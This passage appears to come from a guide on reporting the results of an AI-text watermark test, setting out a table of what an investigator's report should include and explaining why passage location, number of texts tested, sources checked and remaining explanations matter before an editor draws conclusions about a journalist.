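|---|---|
| Text tested | Exact copy, hash, date of test and detector version |
| Length | 1,000 scored tokens |
| Marked passages | One passage of 157 tokens, with its approximate start and end |
| Strength of evidence | p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the passage, corrected for searching every window; no mark found in the other 843 tokens |
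| Number of texts tested | One |
| Sources checked | Links in the article, web search and web archive; the search assistant's log was unavailable |
| Match found | Nearly identical text on a local-history page, archived before the article was commissioned |
| Explanations not excluded | The journalist copied the page; an assistant copied it for her; she generated the text earlier and it later appeared on the page |

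The report should give the location and length of the marked passage, because a short, strongly marked quotation and a long, weakly marked text can give an article the same total score.

The number of texts tested matters because an editor might check a whole archive, or many versions of one article, and report only the positive results.

Under "sources checked", the investigator should say where she looked and what she couldn't obtain, so readers can judge how much an unsuccessful search means. Listing the remaining explanations also gives the journalist something specific to answer, perhaps with notes, drafts or browser history.

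The editor could then write: "This article contains a passage with Anthropic's watermark. The same passage appeared on a public website before we commissioned the article. The test does not show that the journalist used Claude." The last sentence would be true even if the investigator had found no earlier copy.

An editor can't fill in most of the table with a detector that returns only yes or no, as OpenAI's does. Testing each paragraph separately would roughly locate a strong mark, but with a mark as weak as OpenAI's, many marked paragraphs would test negative.
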